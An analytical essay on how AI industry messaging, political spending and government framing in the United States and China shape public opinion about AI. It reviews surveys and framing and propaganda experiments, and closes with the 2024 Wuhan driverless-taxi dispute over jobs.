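| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | July 2025 | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | New safety concerns, which may limit what Meta shares openly |

Promises and warnings need separate counts, as excitement and nervousness do. Amodei gives figures for the harm, while Zuckerberg mentions it in passing. In January 2026 Amodei went further in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, asking whether humanity is mature enough for the power AI will bring.

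Altman's emphasis has moved back and forth between promise and warning. The promise in the table comes from his essay "The Gentle Singularity". *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* (Faster, Please!) treats the essay, starting with its soothing title, as an attempt to persuade as well as inform. The warning comes from a podcast a month later, which *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) describes as a mixture of fears and hopes. In March 2026 Altman told an infrastructure conference that AI was upsetting the balance between labour and capital and that nobody knew what to do about it, according to *Sam Altman admits AI is killing the labor-capital balance* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

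A month later police arrested a man accused of throwing a petrol bomb at Altman's home. Altman then published a post saying that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified" (Semafor, *Altman links attack to ‘great anxiety’ over AI*, 2026). That same month, by contrast, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, wanted the industry to do a much better job of explaining why AI would be good for people and their families (Fortune, 2026).

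By August, Altman had come to share Lehane's view. In a podcast released on the 23rd, according to Washington Examiner's *Sam Altman says AI industry has ‘not done a very good job’* (2026), he complained that people in the industry kept "saying there's a 25% chance we're going to destroy the world". Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI* also quotes his complaint about forecasts that half of all jobs would disappear within a year.

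Altman named nobody, but the numbers resemble Amodei's. In September 2025 Amodei had put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. That phrase is vaguer than "destroying the world", and his jobs forecast covered entry-level office work over several years. If a rival chief executive remembers the warnings in this exaggerated form, many members of the public probably do too.

### Paying for a better image

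In an early campaign, the $25 million *AI for America* initiative, the technology executives' trade body TechNet announced television and digital advertisements saying that AI improves lives, grows the economy and keeps people safe.

The largest effort since then is Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates). It started in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state laws on AI. Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky* (2026) describes an industry trying to focus the public on AI's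 possibilities instead of its potential pitfalls. In the attitude model, this is an attempt to change the weights people give to each.

Much of the advertising about AI itself comes from Build American AI, a nonprofit offshoot that does not have to name its donors. Newsio's *AI super PAC launches $10 million campaign pushing ‘uniform’ national policy* (2025) reports that the group began a $10 million campaign for a national AI policy in November 2025. Axios' *AI advocacy group touts 500,000 supporters* (2026) reports that it claimed 500,000 "grassroots advocates" by February 2026. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads to collect sign-ups, or a little over a dollar per advocate if all of them signed up through the ads.

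The sign-up advertisements used the government's race frame, asking people to help American AI "beat China". Taylor Budowich, a former deputy chief of staff in Trump's White House, started a $100 million effort to promote the administration's AI agenda during the 2026 midterm elections, according to MediaPost's *Group Initiates $100M Ad Campaign Promoting Trump's AI Agenda*. In this campaign the industry and the government use the same frame, so the effects of their messages are especially hard to separate.

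Election spending is a poor measure of how much the public hears about AI. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits that don't disclose donors. That total includes money from both sides of a dispute within the industry, in which Anthropic supports Public First, a rival network that wants stronger safeguards. Stan cites a count of $79 million spent by the two networks and their affiliates on races for 68 seats in Congress.

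Many voters would have learned nothing about AI from the advertisements funded by AI super PACs. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, analysed more than 300 online video campaigns for the investigative group Bellingcat. One advertisement praised a Democrat in Utah for having "fought back against MAGA", and another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". These advertisements may help to elect lawmakers who favour the industry, but they can hardly change how the public sees AI.

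Where AI did become an election issue, it often hurt the industry. Groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by late October only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, which campaign finance observers attributed to the public's souring on AI. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

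Advertising about data centres has not obviously worked either. *Billionaires Pouring Money Into Ads* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that a record 61% of American adults opposed new ones near their homes in August 2026. But Build American AI only began its main data-centre campaign, in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, at the end of that month. Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026) reports that the group then had about $50 million in the bank. Comparing opinion in those states and similar ones, before and after the campaign, would give a much better idea of its effect.

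### Are the warnings marketing?

One main reason critics distrust executives who warn about a technology they keep building is that the warnings may help sell it. Investors could conclude that a machine able to end the world must be very valuable. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) says that many of Altman's statements seem more like "hustles" or "pitches", though its example, "The Gentle Singularity", is a promise rather than a warning.

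Companies' warnings about AI may also help them shape the rules. Aronoff (2026) argues in *Sam Altman's Personal Feelings About AI Are a Huge Distraction* that technology executives benefit when the public discusses their opinions and moral character instead of regulation. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026) reports that the campaign group Public Citizen accuses companies of warning about cyberattacks after helping to block regulations that might have prevented them. David Sacks, an investor who was then Trump's AI adviser, made almost the opposite complaint in October 2025. He accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get regulations that would suit it and damage start-ups.

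Public Citizen believes that AI firms warn about AI while resisting rules, and Sacks believes that Anthropic warns in order to get rules. They can't both be right about the same company, but they could be right about different ones, so it makes sense to judge each company separately.

In February 2015, months before OpenAI existed, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, but Zuckerberg did not. Many of the other signatories were academics with no AI product to sell.

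The warnings have also been bad advertising, at least to ordinary people. Altman thinks they frightened the public, and some people hold them against the industry. One American respondent to a survey by the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, wrote that "AI was a mistake, and the creators of it have said so themselves." The warnings may still have impressed investors, whose reactions don't show up in opinion polls.

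Political spending is better evidence of what a company believes than speeches are, because it costs money. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, and Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with it, on condition that the money not be used in elections. Anthropic's spending matches its warnings, but it doesn't prove that they are sincere, because strict rules could burden small competitors more than a large company that already runs safety tests. Brockman's gifts to Leading the Future are harder to reconcile with Altman's statement that fear of AI is justified, although they are one executive's donations and not company policy. More convincing evidence would be a company's support for a rule that hurt it more than its rivals, or internal messages that matched its public ones.

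Executives who keep building AI may sincerely believe the warnings, although critics often say that anyone who did would stop. An executive who expects rivals to build it anyway may think it safer to stay ahead of them. Altman mocked this reasoning in the August podcast as racing ahead because "otherwise those bad guys will do it first". Even a sincere warning can therefore become an argument for speed, as the race frame is.

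The evidence fits sincere worry better than a sales technique, especially for Amodei, but commercial interest probably influences which remedies companies propose. After OpenAI published a set of policy ideas in April 2026, a former Senate staff member told Fortune (2026) that the ideas were not wrong but lacked real mechanisms for carrying them out. Executives also change their emphasis when public opinion turns against them. *Brace yourself for the AI public relations blitz* (Branch, 2026), an essay by a Public Citizen policy director, attributes Meta's academy for training construction workers and Anthropic's fellowships in nonprofits to the same concern about public relations.

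Whatever their motives, these executives weaken the official message. Americans hear their government promise a golden age, but they also hear the people building AI say that it might go terribly wrong. People may find a warning especially believable when it comes from someone who stands to lose by giving it.

### Chinese companies and the exception at Wuzhen

Chinese companies give the public few such warnings. The Star's *The East-West AI divide*, a reprinted New York Times report, contrasts their focus on everyday uses with American companies' interest in the most advanced models and artificial general intelligence. Chinese firms offer medical chatbots that spare people long hospital waits, and assistants inside map and shopping apps. Some have given away money and luxury cars to attract users.

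This suits Xi Jinping, who has told the industry to "prioritise practical application", but companies would have reasons to do it without being told, because Alibaba, ByteDance and Meituan constantly compete for customers. A person who likes AI because an app helped them choose shoes may have formed that opinion more from using the product than from any message about it from the company or the Party.

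Company executives can discuss job losses if they ask the state to deal with them. Liu Qingfeng, chief executive of the speech-recognition company iFLYTEK, is also a deputy in China's national legislature. In 2025 he proposed special unemployment insurance for workers replaced by AI and a grace period of six to twelve months before layoffs, according to Stephen G.'s *China on AI Job Loss*. His proposal follows the official account, in which AI's risks are real and the state manages them.

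In November 2025, Chen Deli, a senior researcher at the AI company DeepSeek, spoke at the World Internet Conference, which the Chinese government organises in the eastern town of Wuzhen. It was the company's first public appearance in almost a year. RTHK's *DeepSeek rep warns of huge job losses as AI improves* (2025) reports that Chen was pessimistic about AI's future effect on humanity. According to TMTPost's *DeepSeek Researcher Warns of AI's Long-Term Risks at World Internet Conference*, he said AI would be a great help in the near term, could start replacing some work within five to ten years, and could take over most human work within ten to twenty. Chen wanted technology companies to act as "defenders" and to tell the public which jobs would go first.

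The speech attracted a lot of attention. In the Taiwanese technology newspaper Digitimes, Chang called Chen the most closely watched speaker at an event where the founder of the robot maker Unitree also appeared. Thorbecke (2025) said in the Bloomberg column *DeepSeek Is Warning of a Jobpocalypse* that Chen had touched on a subject "Beijing has spent years trying to bury".

That seems too strong. The State Council's AI+ plan had told officials to assess risks to employment three months earlier, and the organisers of a government conference gave DeepSeek a platform. Media in mainland China and Hong Kong's public broadcaster reported the warning. Chen also placed the responsibility on companies and criticised nobody in government, and criticism of that sort is usually tolerated in China. In guidelines issued in October 2026, the State Council asked employers to warn workers whom AI would affect.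 This is close to what Chen wanted, although there is no evidence that the speech influenced the guidelines.

Chen's warning resembles Amodei's, but American executives have repeated their warnings for years, and politicians quote them against the industry. Chen's one speech, however widely reported, is unlikely to have done much to counter the hopeful message that Chinese people hear every week.

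### How the statements land

The Institute for Family Studies tested several of these messages on American voters. For *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, Toscano and Stone (2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people, some in a national sample and others in six states. They showed respondents five statements in random order, without saying who had made them.

| Statement | Agree, % | Disagree, % |
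|---|---|---|
| Pope Leo XIV: people who build AI must cultivate moral discernment | 60 | at most 40 |
| Josh Hawley, Republican senator: AI works against the working man and serves a rich elite | 44 | at most 24 |
| Sam Altman: AI will bring enormous gains by speeding up science | 38 | 18 |
| David Sacks: America must cut red tape to help its companies win | 35 | 21 |
| Marc Andreessen: AI may be the best thing civilisation has made, and developing it is a moral obligation | 32 | 31 |

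The "at most" figures follow from Toscano and Stone's finding that the Pope's and Hawley's statements had the highest net agreement, so both exceeded the 20 points for Altman's statement.

Hiding the speakers' names removed the elite cues, so the survey is better evidence about frames than a poll asking whether people agree with Altman. But the statements differ in too many ways for the results to show that critics are more persuasive than the industry. Someone who loves AI can agree with the Pope that its builders need morals. A person could reject Andreessen's statement because they disagree that AI is a supreme achievement, that they shouldn't fear it, or that developing it is a duty.

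Of the industry's three statements, Altman's, which was about science, did best. About 44% of respondents neither agreed nor disagreed with it, so either side may still be able to persuade many people. The survey did not include any of the executives' warnings, so it did not measure how the public reacts to them.

Agreement also doesn't show that a statement changed anybody's mind. Before seeing the statements, 29% of voters had called AI intriguing or exciting and 71% had called it concerning or a big threat. The 32% who agreed with Andreessen may be the people who already liked AI. Toscano and Stone take the closeness of 29% and 32% as a sign that respondents were paying attention.

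The institute campaigns against Leading the Future's main goal, a federal law that would stop states from regulating AI. The institute's survey also tested how supporting the law affects a candidate, by describing to each respondent a hypothetical congressional candidate whose party and position on AI were chosen at random. In the 17 states where Trump did best in 2024, voters of both parties were much less willing to back a Republican who supported the law. Elsewhere, supporting it did not hurt Republicans. Yet Leading the Future had considerable success in real Republican primaries in 2026. Survey respondents had to consider the candidate's position on AI, but the advertisements that primary voters saw were often about something else.

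Companies' hopes for AI may be sincere, because many people who work on it share them. Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026) compares what AI experts and the American public expect from AI over the next 20 years.

| Expect a positive effect, % | AI experts | US public | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| How people do their jobs | 73 | 23 | 50 |
| The economy | 69 | 21 | 48 |
| Medical care | 84 | 44 | 40 |
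| School education | 61 | 24 | 37 |

The experts have a stake in AI, but they also know more about it than most people do. They are less optimistic about the number of jobs than about how people will do them. 39% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs, and 19% expect more. The warnings about employment therefore also reflect a common opinion among experts.

The public is about twice as hopeful about AI's effect on medicine as about its effect on jobs or the economy, which fits the relatively good reception of Altman's statement about science. Leading the Future and Build American AI have concentrated on AI's economic benefits, but only 21% of Americans expect AI to be good for the economy.

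## Testing in experiments whether a frame changes opinion

The American voters who agreed with Sam Altman's statement about science may already have thought so before reading it. To tell whether a message changes opinion, researchers need to know what the same people would have thought without it. They can't observe this directly, but a randomised experiment can estimate it. Experiments show that official frames can move opinion in China and that articles about AI can move it in the United States, usually by modest amounts. There seems to be no published experiment that shows Chinese respondents their own government's frames about AI, so any conclusion about that case has to be inferred from these other experiments.

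### What random assignment adds

In *Framing Foreign Aid*, Shen and Huang (2026) report a correlation and an experiment whose results conflict. They surveyed 2,959 Chinese internet users about their country's foreign aid. People who said they saw more news about foreign aid also supported it more, as one would expect if the news persuades. But nationalism, interest in politics and satisfaction with life were also correlated with support. After Shen and Huang controlled for these and for demographic differences, the coefficient linking news to support fell from 0.118 to 0.064, so almost half of the correlation reflected the kind of person who follows such news.

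The other half may reflect traits that nobody measured, such as a readiness to give approved answers. People may also look for news about things they already like. The Chinese survey that linked television viewing to optimism about AI has the same weaknesses.

Shen and Huang then had a computer decide at random who would read a passage praising Chinese aid and who would read only a neutral definition of it. Chance makes two large groups alike on average, even in traits that nobody thought to measure. If their answers differ afterwards, the cause is either the passage or luck, and researchers can calculate how large a difference luck tends to produce:

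standard error = standard deviation × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. A difference of about twice the standard error is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Dividing an effect by the standard deviation puts experiments that used different questions on one scale. If a public is evenly split on a question and opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.2 standard deviations moves about 8 people in every 100 to the other side, and a shift of 0.4 moves about 16.

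### Official frames in Chinese experiments

Pan and colleagues made six two-minute clips in the style of China's evening news, with a professionally trained newsreader. Three were about state-owned companies. One argued that market competition makes these companies efficient, another argued that they serve the public, and the third gave background without taking a position. The other three covered China's territorial dispute with the Philippines, stressing shared prosperity, national sovereignty or neither. The same academic appeared in all the clips on a topic, so the results could not be due to one clip having a more likeable expert. Each of the 830 respondents watched one clip on each topic.

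The clip about efficiency moved views on economic policy about 0.3 standard deviations towards the market, and the clip about public welfare moved them about 0.2 the other way, leaving the two groups half a standard deviation apart on an issue that most of them already knew about. On the Philippines, the shifts were 0.19 towards cooperation and 0.26 towards a harder line. People's views shifted regardless of their prior beliefs, and those who knew more about politics sometimes shifted further. One would expect this pattern under a mainstream consensus.

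The clips did not change trust in the government, patriotism or people's willingness to complain. A short broadcast can evidently persuade people to support a policy without improving their opinion of the government that made it. If Chinese people are calm about AI partly because they trust the state to manage it, a few broadcasts about AI probably did not create that trust.

Unexpectedly, both the conciliatory and the aggressive foreign policy clips also increased support for state control of companies. Pan and colleagues suggest that thinking about the national interest brings the state's role to mind. A broadcast about AI and national strength could similarly change who people think should control AI without mentioning control.

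Shen and Huang's experiment, by contrast, found no average effect. Each of its five passages, taken from People's Daily, stressed economic returns, global leadership, rivalry with the West, foreign praise or humanitarian duty. Showing half of the readers the newspaper's name made no difference. All five passages raised support slightly, but none of the increases was statistically significant.

The sample was large enough to make this informative. About 420 people read each passage, counting both versions, so the standard error for a comparison with the neutral definition was about 0.07 standard deviations. The experiment would have detected an effect of 0.2 standard deviations about 80% of the time. The frames were probably weaker than those in the clips. Video may persuade better than text. Chinese officials have also argued both sides of the dispute over state companies, but they have praised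 foreign aid since Mao's time.

Shen and Huang also cite a 2025 analysis of 48 propaganda experiments in China, more than half of which found no significant effect. This count may understate the effect of propaganda, because an experiment with 100 people in each group will miss a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations about seven times in ten. *Authoritarian Propaganda is Effective Across Political Contexts and Audiences*, a reanalysis of experiments presented at a conference in April 2026, finds that propaganda improves people's ratings of a government's performance and shifts their views on policy to a similar degree among many kinds of audience. The two findings are compatible if most effects are real but small.

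### What happens when people can get round the censors

The experiments above add an official message, whereas Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, gave people a way to escape one. They studied about 1,800 university students in Beijing for 18 months from late 2015. Some received free software, worth $25 a month, for reaching websites that China blocks. Some of these students were also encouraged for four months to read foreign news, first through newsletters and then through four quizzes. The answers were on the front page of the New York Times's Chinese edition, and each correct one earned $2.50.

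Free access alone did very little. Nearly half of the students never used the software, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked news sites. But students who also received encouragement kept reading foreign news after the quizzes stopped, and about 23% of the newly exposed students paid to keep their access after the free period. They came to trust foreign outlets more, which suggests that they had avoided them because they underestimated their value.

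They also became more pessimistic about China's economic growth, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan on studying abroad. Chen and Yang ranked students on knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and plans together, and found that access plus encouragement had moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th, which is about 0.2 standard deviations on a bell curve. That effect is no larger than that of some two-minute clips, but students still showed it more than a year after the last quiz.

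The growth forecasts may be relevant to opinion about AI. Chinese respondents are much more hopeful than Americans about what AI will do for their country's economy, and part of that hope could be general optimism about the economy, which the students lost when they read foreign news. This is a guess, because the students did not answer questions about AI.

The students at Beijing universities seem to have answered honestly, since 69.7% did not trust the central government in a list experiment and 68.9% said the same when asked directly. They are clearly unlike the respondents in other surveys who overstated their trust, and foreign news may also sway them more easily than it would an older, less educated public.

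News of sensitive events did not spread far between students. When a student who read foreign sites knew about such an event, their roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a quiz question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculate that giving many more students access to these sites, without encouraging them to use it, would not have informed the rest. A foreign report on the dangers of AI would probably also reach few people beyond those who looked for it, so censorship can keep a public hopeful about AI even when people can get round it cheaply.

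### Frames about AI

Most of the experiments on AI come from the United States. In an early one, some people read a sentence saying that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, while others read one saying that it brings many dangers and could end humanity. Of those who read the hopeful sentence, 59% supported developing AI, compared with 55% of those who read the frightening one and 58% of those who read neither.

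In May 2024 a team with funding from Georgia State University tested longer texts. About 3,000 Americans read a definition of AI, and some of them also read one of two invented news articles, one hopeful and one pessimistic, of about 400 words each. Both articles covered health care, jobs, public safety and education. In the hopeful article AI personalised children's lessons, and in the pessimistic one it left children unable to write.

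On a seven-point scale, the hopeful article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points and the frightening one lowered it by 0.67. The reported figures imply a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so the effects were roughly 0.14 and 0.38 standard deviations. The frightening article also raised support for federal regulation by about 0.12, while the hopeful one had no significant effect on it.

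These effects may be slightly too large. The team removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but this check could not remove anyone from the comparison group, which received no article. That group may therefore have contained more careless participants. Each article also combined several frames, so the experiment can't show whether the paragraph about jobs had a larger effect than the one about schools.

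In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) studied only environmental harm. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI could help cut buildings' energy use, and two read that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. In each pair, one group saw the claim attributed to scientists and the other saw it attributed to a news report. The fifth group read nothing.

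On a scale from −100 to 100, the hopeful text raised the average rating of AI's effect on the environment by 20.5 points (about 0.36 standard deviations), and the critical text lowered it by 29.4 points (about 0.49). The effects on other opinions were weaker. The critical text made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity, by about 0.17 standard deviations, and raised support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies by about 0.11. According to the paper's summary, the hopeful text lowered support for such rules, but the drop of about 0.08 was not statistically significant. As in Shen and Huang's experiment, the source of the message made little difference.

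These texts contain figures that were probably new to many readers, whereas Pan and colleagues deliberately left out new facts. The figures changed people's evaluations of AI as well as the weights they gave to its features, so the American results combine the effects of framing and persuasion. This makes them closer to the effect of a news report but a poorer test of framing theory.

People who study present-day harms, such as biased software, often worry that talk of extinction will distract the public from those harms. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Warnings of extinction did not displace concern about present harms. In the earlier example of the attitude model, more weight on one feature meant less on another. Worries about AI don't seem to compete in this way, so a government can't assume that raising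 one fear will reduce the others.

The table gives the main results on the common scale, with signs showing the direction of change. The American figures are approximate because they use standard deviations calculated from published standard errors or percentages.

| Experiment | Message | Opinion measured | Effect, standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, China | Markets make state companies efficient | Support for market reform | +0.3 |
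| Pan and colleagues, China | State companies serve the public | Support for market reform | −0.2 |
| Shen and Huang, China | Five official frames | Support for foreign aid | Slightly positive, none significant |
| Chen and Yang, China | Access to foreign news, with encouragement | Knowledge, beliefs, attitudes and plans combined | About 0.2, away from the official view |
| One-sentence frames, US | AI is dangerous | Support for developing AI | −0.06 |
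| Invented articles, US | Benefits of AI | Support for developing AI | +0.14 |
| Invented articles, US | Risks of AI | Support for developing AI | −0.38 |
| Brodeur and colleagues, US | AI saves energy | Belief that AI helps the environment | +0.36 |
| Brodeur and colleagues, US | AI wastes energy | Belief that AI helps the environment | −0.49 |
| Brodeur and colleagues, US | AI wastes energy | Support for regulating AI companies | +0.11 |

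In all three American experiments in the table, the warning changed people's opinions more than the promise did. If the same is true in China, censors who remove a frightening story may do more for public optimism than journalists who write a hopeful one. But the texts were not perfectly matched. Brodeur and colleagues point out that their hopeful text was only about buildings, while their critical one was about AI in general. Americans were also already worried, and a warning may work best on people who half believe it.

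Messages also changed opinion most on the subject they discussed. A text about electricity had about four times as much effect on beliefs about the environment as on support for regulation, and the Chinese clips changed views on policy but not trust in the government. A broadcast about AI in hospitals may therefore raise hopes for medicine much more than it changes answers to Ipsos' general question about benefits and drawbacks.

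### People who have heard it all before

An experiment measures the effect of one more message. In China, both the people who watch the clip and the comparison group have already seen official messages. If years of broadcasts have changed opinions in both groups, the experiment will miss that change.

For example, suppose that each time a viewer hears a message, her opinion moves a fifth of the remaining distance towards the official position. The first hearing moves her 20% of the way. After ten hearings she has moved 89%, and the eleventh adds only about two percentage points. A researcher who showed her the message at that point would find almost no effect, even though the earlier hearings had moved her most of the way.

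Shen and Huang explain their result this way. About 36% of their respondents often saw news about foreign aid, and another 32% sometimes did. The passages seemed to have more effect on people who never saw such news than on people who saw it daily, as the explanation predicts. But these two groups together made up only about 3% of the sample, some 90 people spread over 14 versions of the text. The contrast therefore comes either from very few people or from a trend estimated mostly from the respondents in between.

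A more basic problem with the explanation is that it lets a researcher count both an effect and the lack of one as evidence that propaganda works. Pan and colleagues' results do count against the explanation to some extent, since most of their respondents already knew about the issues and still changed their opinions. A defender could reply that those respondents had heard the state take both positions over the years, so neither frame had lost its effect.

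AI in China is more like foreign aid than state companies, because officials have consistently praised its economic benefits since 2017. Chinese respondents who watched another hopeful clip about AI might well not react, and researchers would not know whether the clip was unpersuasive or earlier messages had already persuaded them. Researchers would learn more by showing them a critical report, because people who have rarely heard a serious argument against AI should react to it more strongly than Americans, who have heard many.

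### Attention, rivals and time

Experiments can also make messages look more powerful than they are, because participants have to read or watch them. According to Pan and colleagues, only 4.6% of people in China with access to television watch the evening news on a typical night.

Shen (2025), in *The effects of forced versus selective exposure to propaganda in China*, measured how much this matters. (This is a different Shen from the co-author of the foreign aid study.) In six online surveys between 2019 and 2021, with about 800 people in each, chance put respondents into one of three groups. The first had to read a propaganda article, the second had to read an ordinary one, and the third chose from the headlines. Because the groups were alike at the start, the same share of each would have picked propaganda if they had had the choice. This makes it possible to estimate two separate effects:

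effect on people who would choose propaganda = (average of the free-choice group − average of the ordinary-article group) ÷ share who chose propaganda

effect on people who would avoid it = (average of the propaganda group − average of the free-choice group) ÷ share who avoided it

Across the six surveys, requiring people to read propaganda raised their support for the regime by 0.171 points on an index. The increase came entirely from people who would have avoided the article if given the choice. Their support rose by 0.460, while support among those who would have chosen to read it fell by a negligible 0.054. These three effects imply that about 56% of people chose propaganda. In the free-choice group, having propaganda on offer therefore changed average support by about 0.56 × −0.054, or −0.03, which is close to zero.

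The calculation assumes that people who would choose propaganda react to it the same way when they have no choice, and about 80% of the respondents were 30 or younger. Still, the pattern appeared in all six surveys. It suggests that official messages have the most influence where people can't avoid them, as in the many public institutions whose staff have to study Party material. Reluctant readers rated the subject as more important and easier to understand, so Shen thinks they may justify the effort by deciding that the subject was worth reading about.

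Paying close attention for weeks can have the opposite effect. In *Still Watching, Less Persuaded*, researchers asked 1,176 Russians to spend four weeks analysing how television news reported events. Some analysed only state channels, and others also analysed a more balanced one. Two weeks later both groups supported the regime less, although they trusted and watched state media as much as before. Studying how journalists put a story together is evidently very different from reading an article because a survey requires it. Experiments that repeat an official message over several weeks would be closer to ordinary viewing than either.

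Most experiments also show each person only one side. This is fairly realistic for China, and Pan and colleagues designed their clips with a mainstream consensus in mind. It is less realistic for the United States, where someone who reads that AI will improve schools is likely to read soon afterwards that it will ruin them. If the effects of the two invented articles added up, a person who read both would be about 0.24 standard deviations less supportive of AI than someone who read neither. The effects may not add up, since one article can give a reader reasons to doubt the other.

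A few American experiments have shown people competing frames. In *Artists or art thieves?*, Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2024) showed some of their 1,035 respondents tweets with competing interpretations of AI image generators, while others saw the generators presented only as real art or only through artists' concerns or outrage. Image generators are a narrow topic, though, and researchers have yet to run the same test with a government's promises about AI and warnings from scientists or unions.

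Researchers also tend to test frames they expect to work. For example, the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports on frames that its staff refined over several rounds of testing with 8,255 Americans. A frame refined this way will usually be stronger than the one in a typical ministerial speech.

The final difficulty is knowing how long the effects persist. The American teams measured opinions within minutes of the message. Pan and colleagues surveyed people again after 48 hours, reaching 353 of the 556 they tried to contact. The groups that had watched opposing clips still differed on both issues, but only the public-welfare frame still had a clear effect compared with the neutral clips. Two days is a short interval, and the people who responded again may have been the more interested ones.

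Fading matters much less when a message is repeated every night. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one broadcast moves a viewer's opinion by 0.05 standard deviations and that a tenth of the accumulated effect disappears each day. If she sees the broadcast once, hardly any of the effect remains after a month. If she sees it every evening, her opinion settles 0.05 ÷ 0.1 = 0.5 standard deviations from where it began. Each broadcast would probably add less after many repetitions, but a government with a nightly programme could still have far more influence than the effect of a single clip suggests.

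Repetition may still fail when people most want to know the truth. *Twisted tongue* points out that most research on propaganda was done in normal times, and that people have more reason to examine official claims during a crisis. Respondents who accept a reassuring clip about AI in normal times might reject it a week after an AI system has killed someone.

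## Tracking opinion when the official message changes

Experiments can't reproduce years of official messages, but governments sometimes change what they tell a whole country. If official framing leads opinion, opinion should shift in the same direction after such a change, mostly among people who listen to the government. China, the United States and Britain have all changed how they present AI since 2023.

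The main weakness of this test is that events can change both the official message and public opinion. If a driverless taxi kills a child and a minister promises stricter rules the same week, the next monthly poll will find more worry after the minister's speech, although the accident caused both the worry and the speech. Officials also watch opinion, so they may change their message because the public's mood has already changed.

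A comparison group helps. If some people follow the speaker and others don't, but both live through the same events, a researcher can calculate

effect of the message = change among followers − change among everyone else

This assumes that events alone would have moved both groups equally. Messages that go against events are the most informative. If a leader dismisses a danger while warnings about it are increasing, the warnings can't easily explain a fall in worry among the leader's supporters.

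### Wuhan and the fear for jobs

In 2024 the technology company Baidu was introducing driverless taxis in Wuhan, where taxi drivers had been under pressure from ride-hailing apps for years. In late June a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers. According to Sheehan, most of the letter was about the apps, but the passages on driverless cars started an argument online. A couple of weeks later one of Baidu's cars hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously injured. People disagreed about the accident, but talk of lost livelihoods kept growing until it became a top trending topic on Chinese social media.

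Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by repeatedly hailing the cars and cancelling at the last minute. Sheehan could find no record of this "strike" online, so it remains a rumour. Censors may have removed the evidence, though they are rarely that thorough.

Several influential people in Chinese AI policy separately told Sheehan that the Wuhan dispute had changed how officials thought about jobs. Their accounts are better evidence than timing alone, but people can credit a vivid event with a change that happened more gradually. Young people had struggled to find work since the Covid lockdowns ended in late 2022, and many employers had cut pay.

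Sheehan has also twice asked roughly a dozen people who inform Chinese regulation and company policy to rank seven AI risks for the coming decade by how much each worried them. Jobs ranked sixth in early 2024, before the dispute, and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation and far ahead of the other five. Sheehan calls the exercise very unscientific, because the group is small and selected and its members may not say what they really think. They are also advisers, so their answers don't represent the views of the public or the top leadership. Two rounds can't separate the effect of Wuhan from that of a weak labour market or better AI models.

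Still, the dates suggest that public anger came before the change in the official message. A safety framework published about two months after the outcry still described the effect on employment blandly, and official documents became blunt about job losses only in the second half of 2025. Sheehan reports two earlier cases in which public discussion influenced officials: a viral magazine story shaped China's first AI regulation, and online arguments about face-swapping apps first drew the Party's attention to deepfakes. Officials who censor the internet have to read it closely, so they learn early what people are angry about.

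Employers may have influenced the leadership as well. Semafor relays a Wall Street Journal report that warnings from China's largest employers in 2025 left a vice premier "shaken". Sheehan had heard that He Lifeng, a vice premier, was personally worried about AI and jobs and had commissioned a study, but stresses that this is a rumour. If the employers' warnings mattered most, officials were responding to private information from the same companies whose actions the public was responding to.

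The share of Chinese industrial enterprises using AI models and agents rose from 9.6% in 2024 to 47.5% in 2025, according to the market research firm IDC, cited in *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders* (Chan and Fu, 2026). An increase that large could frighten workers regardless of what newspapers said.

Reporting from the summer of 2026 suggests that many people's fears about AI came from work. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* describes Elowen Wu, an economics graduate who felt "very afraid" after an internship at an AI start-up showed her what the technology could do. Fei Zhaojun, a programmer in Beijing, lost his job along with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked whether AI could soon replace human coders. Fei said people have to use AI because everyone else is using it.

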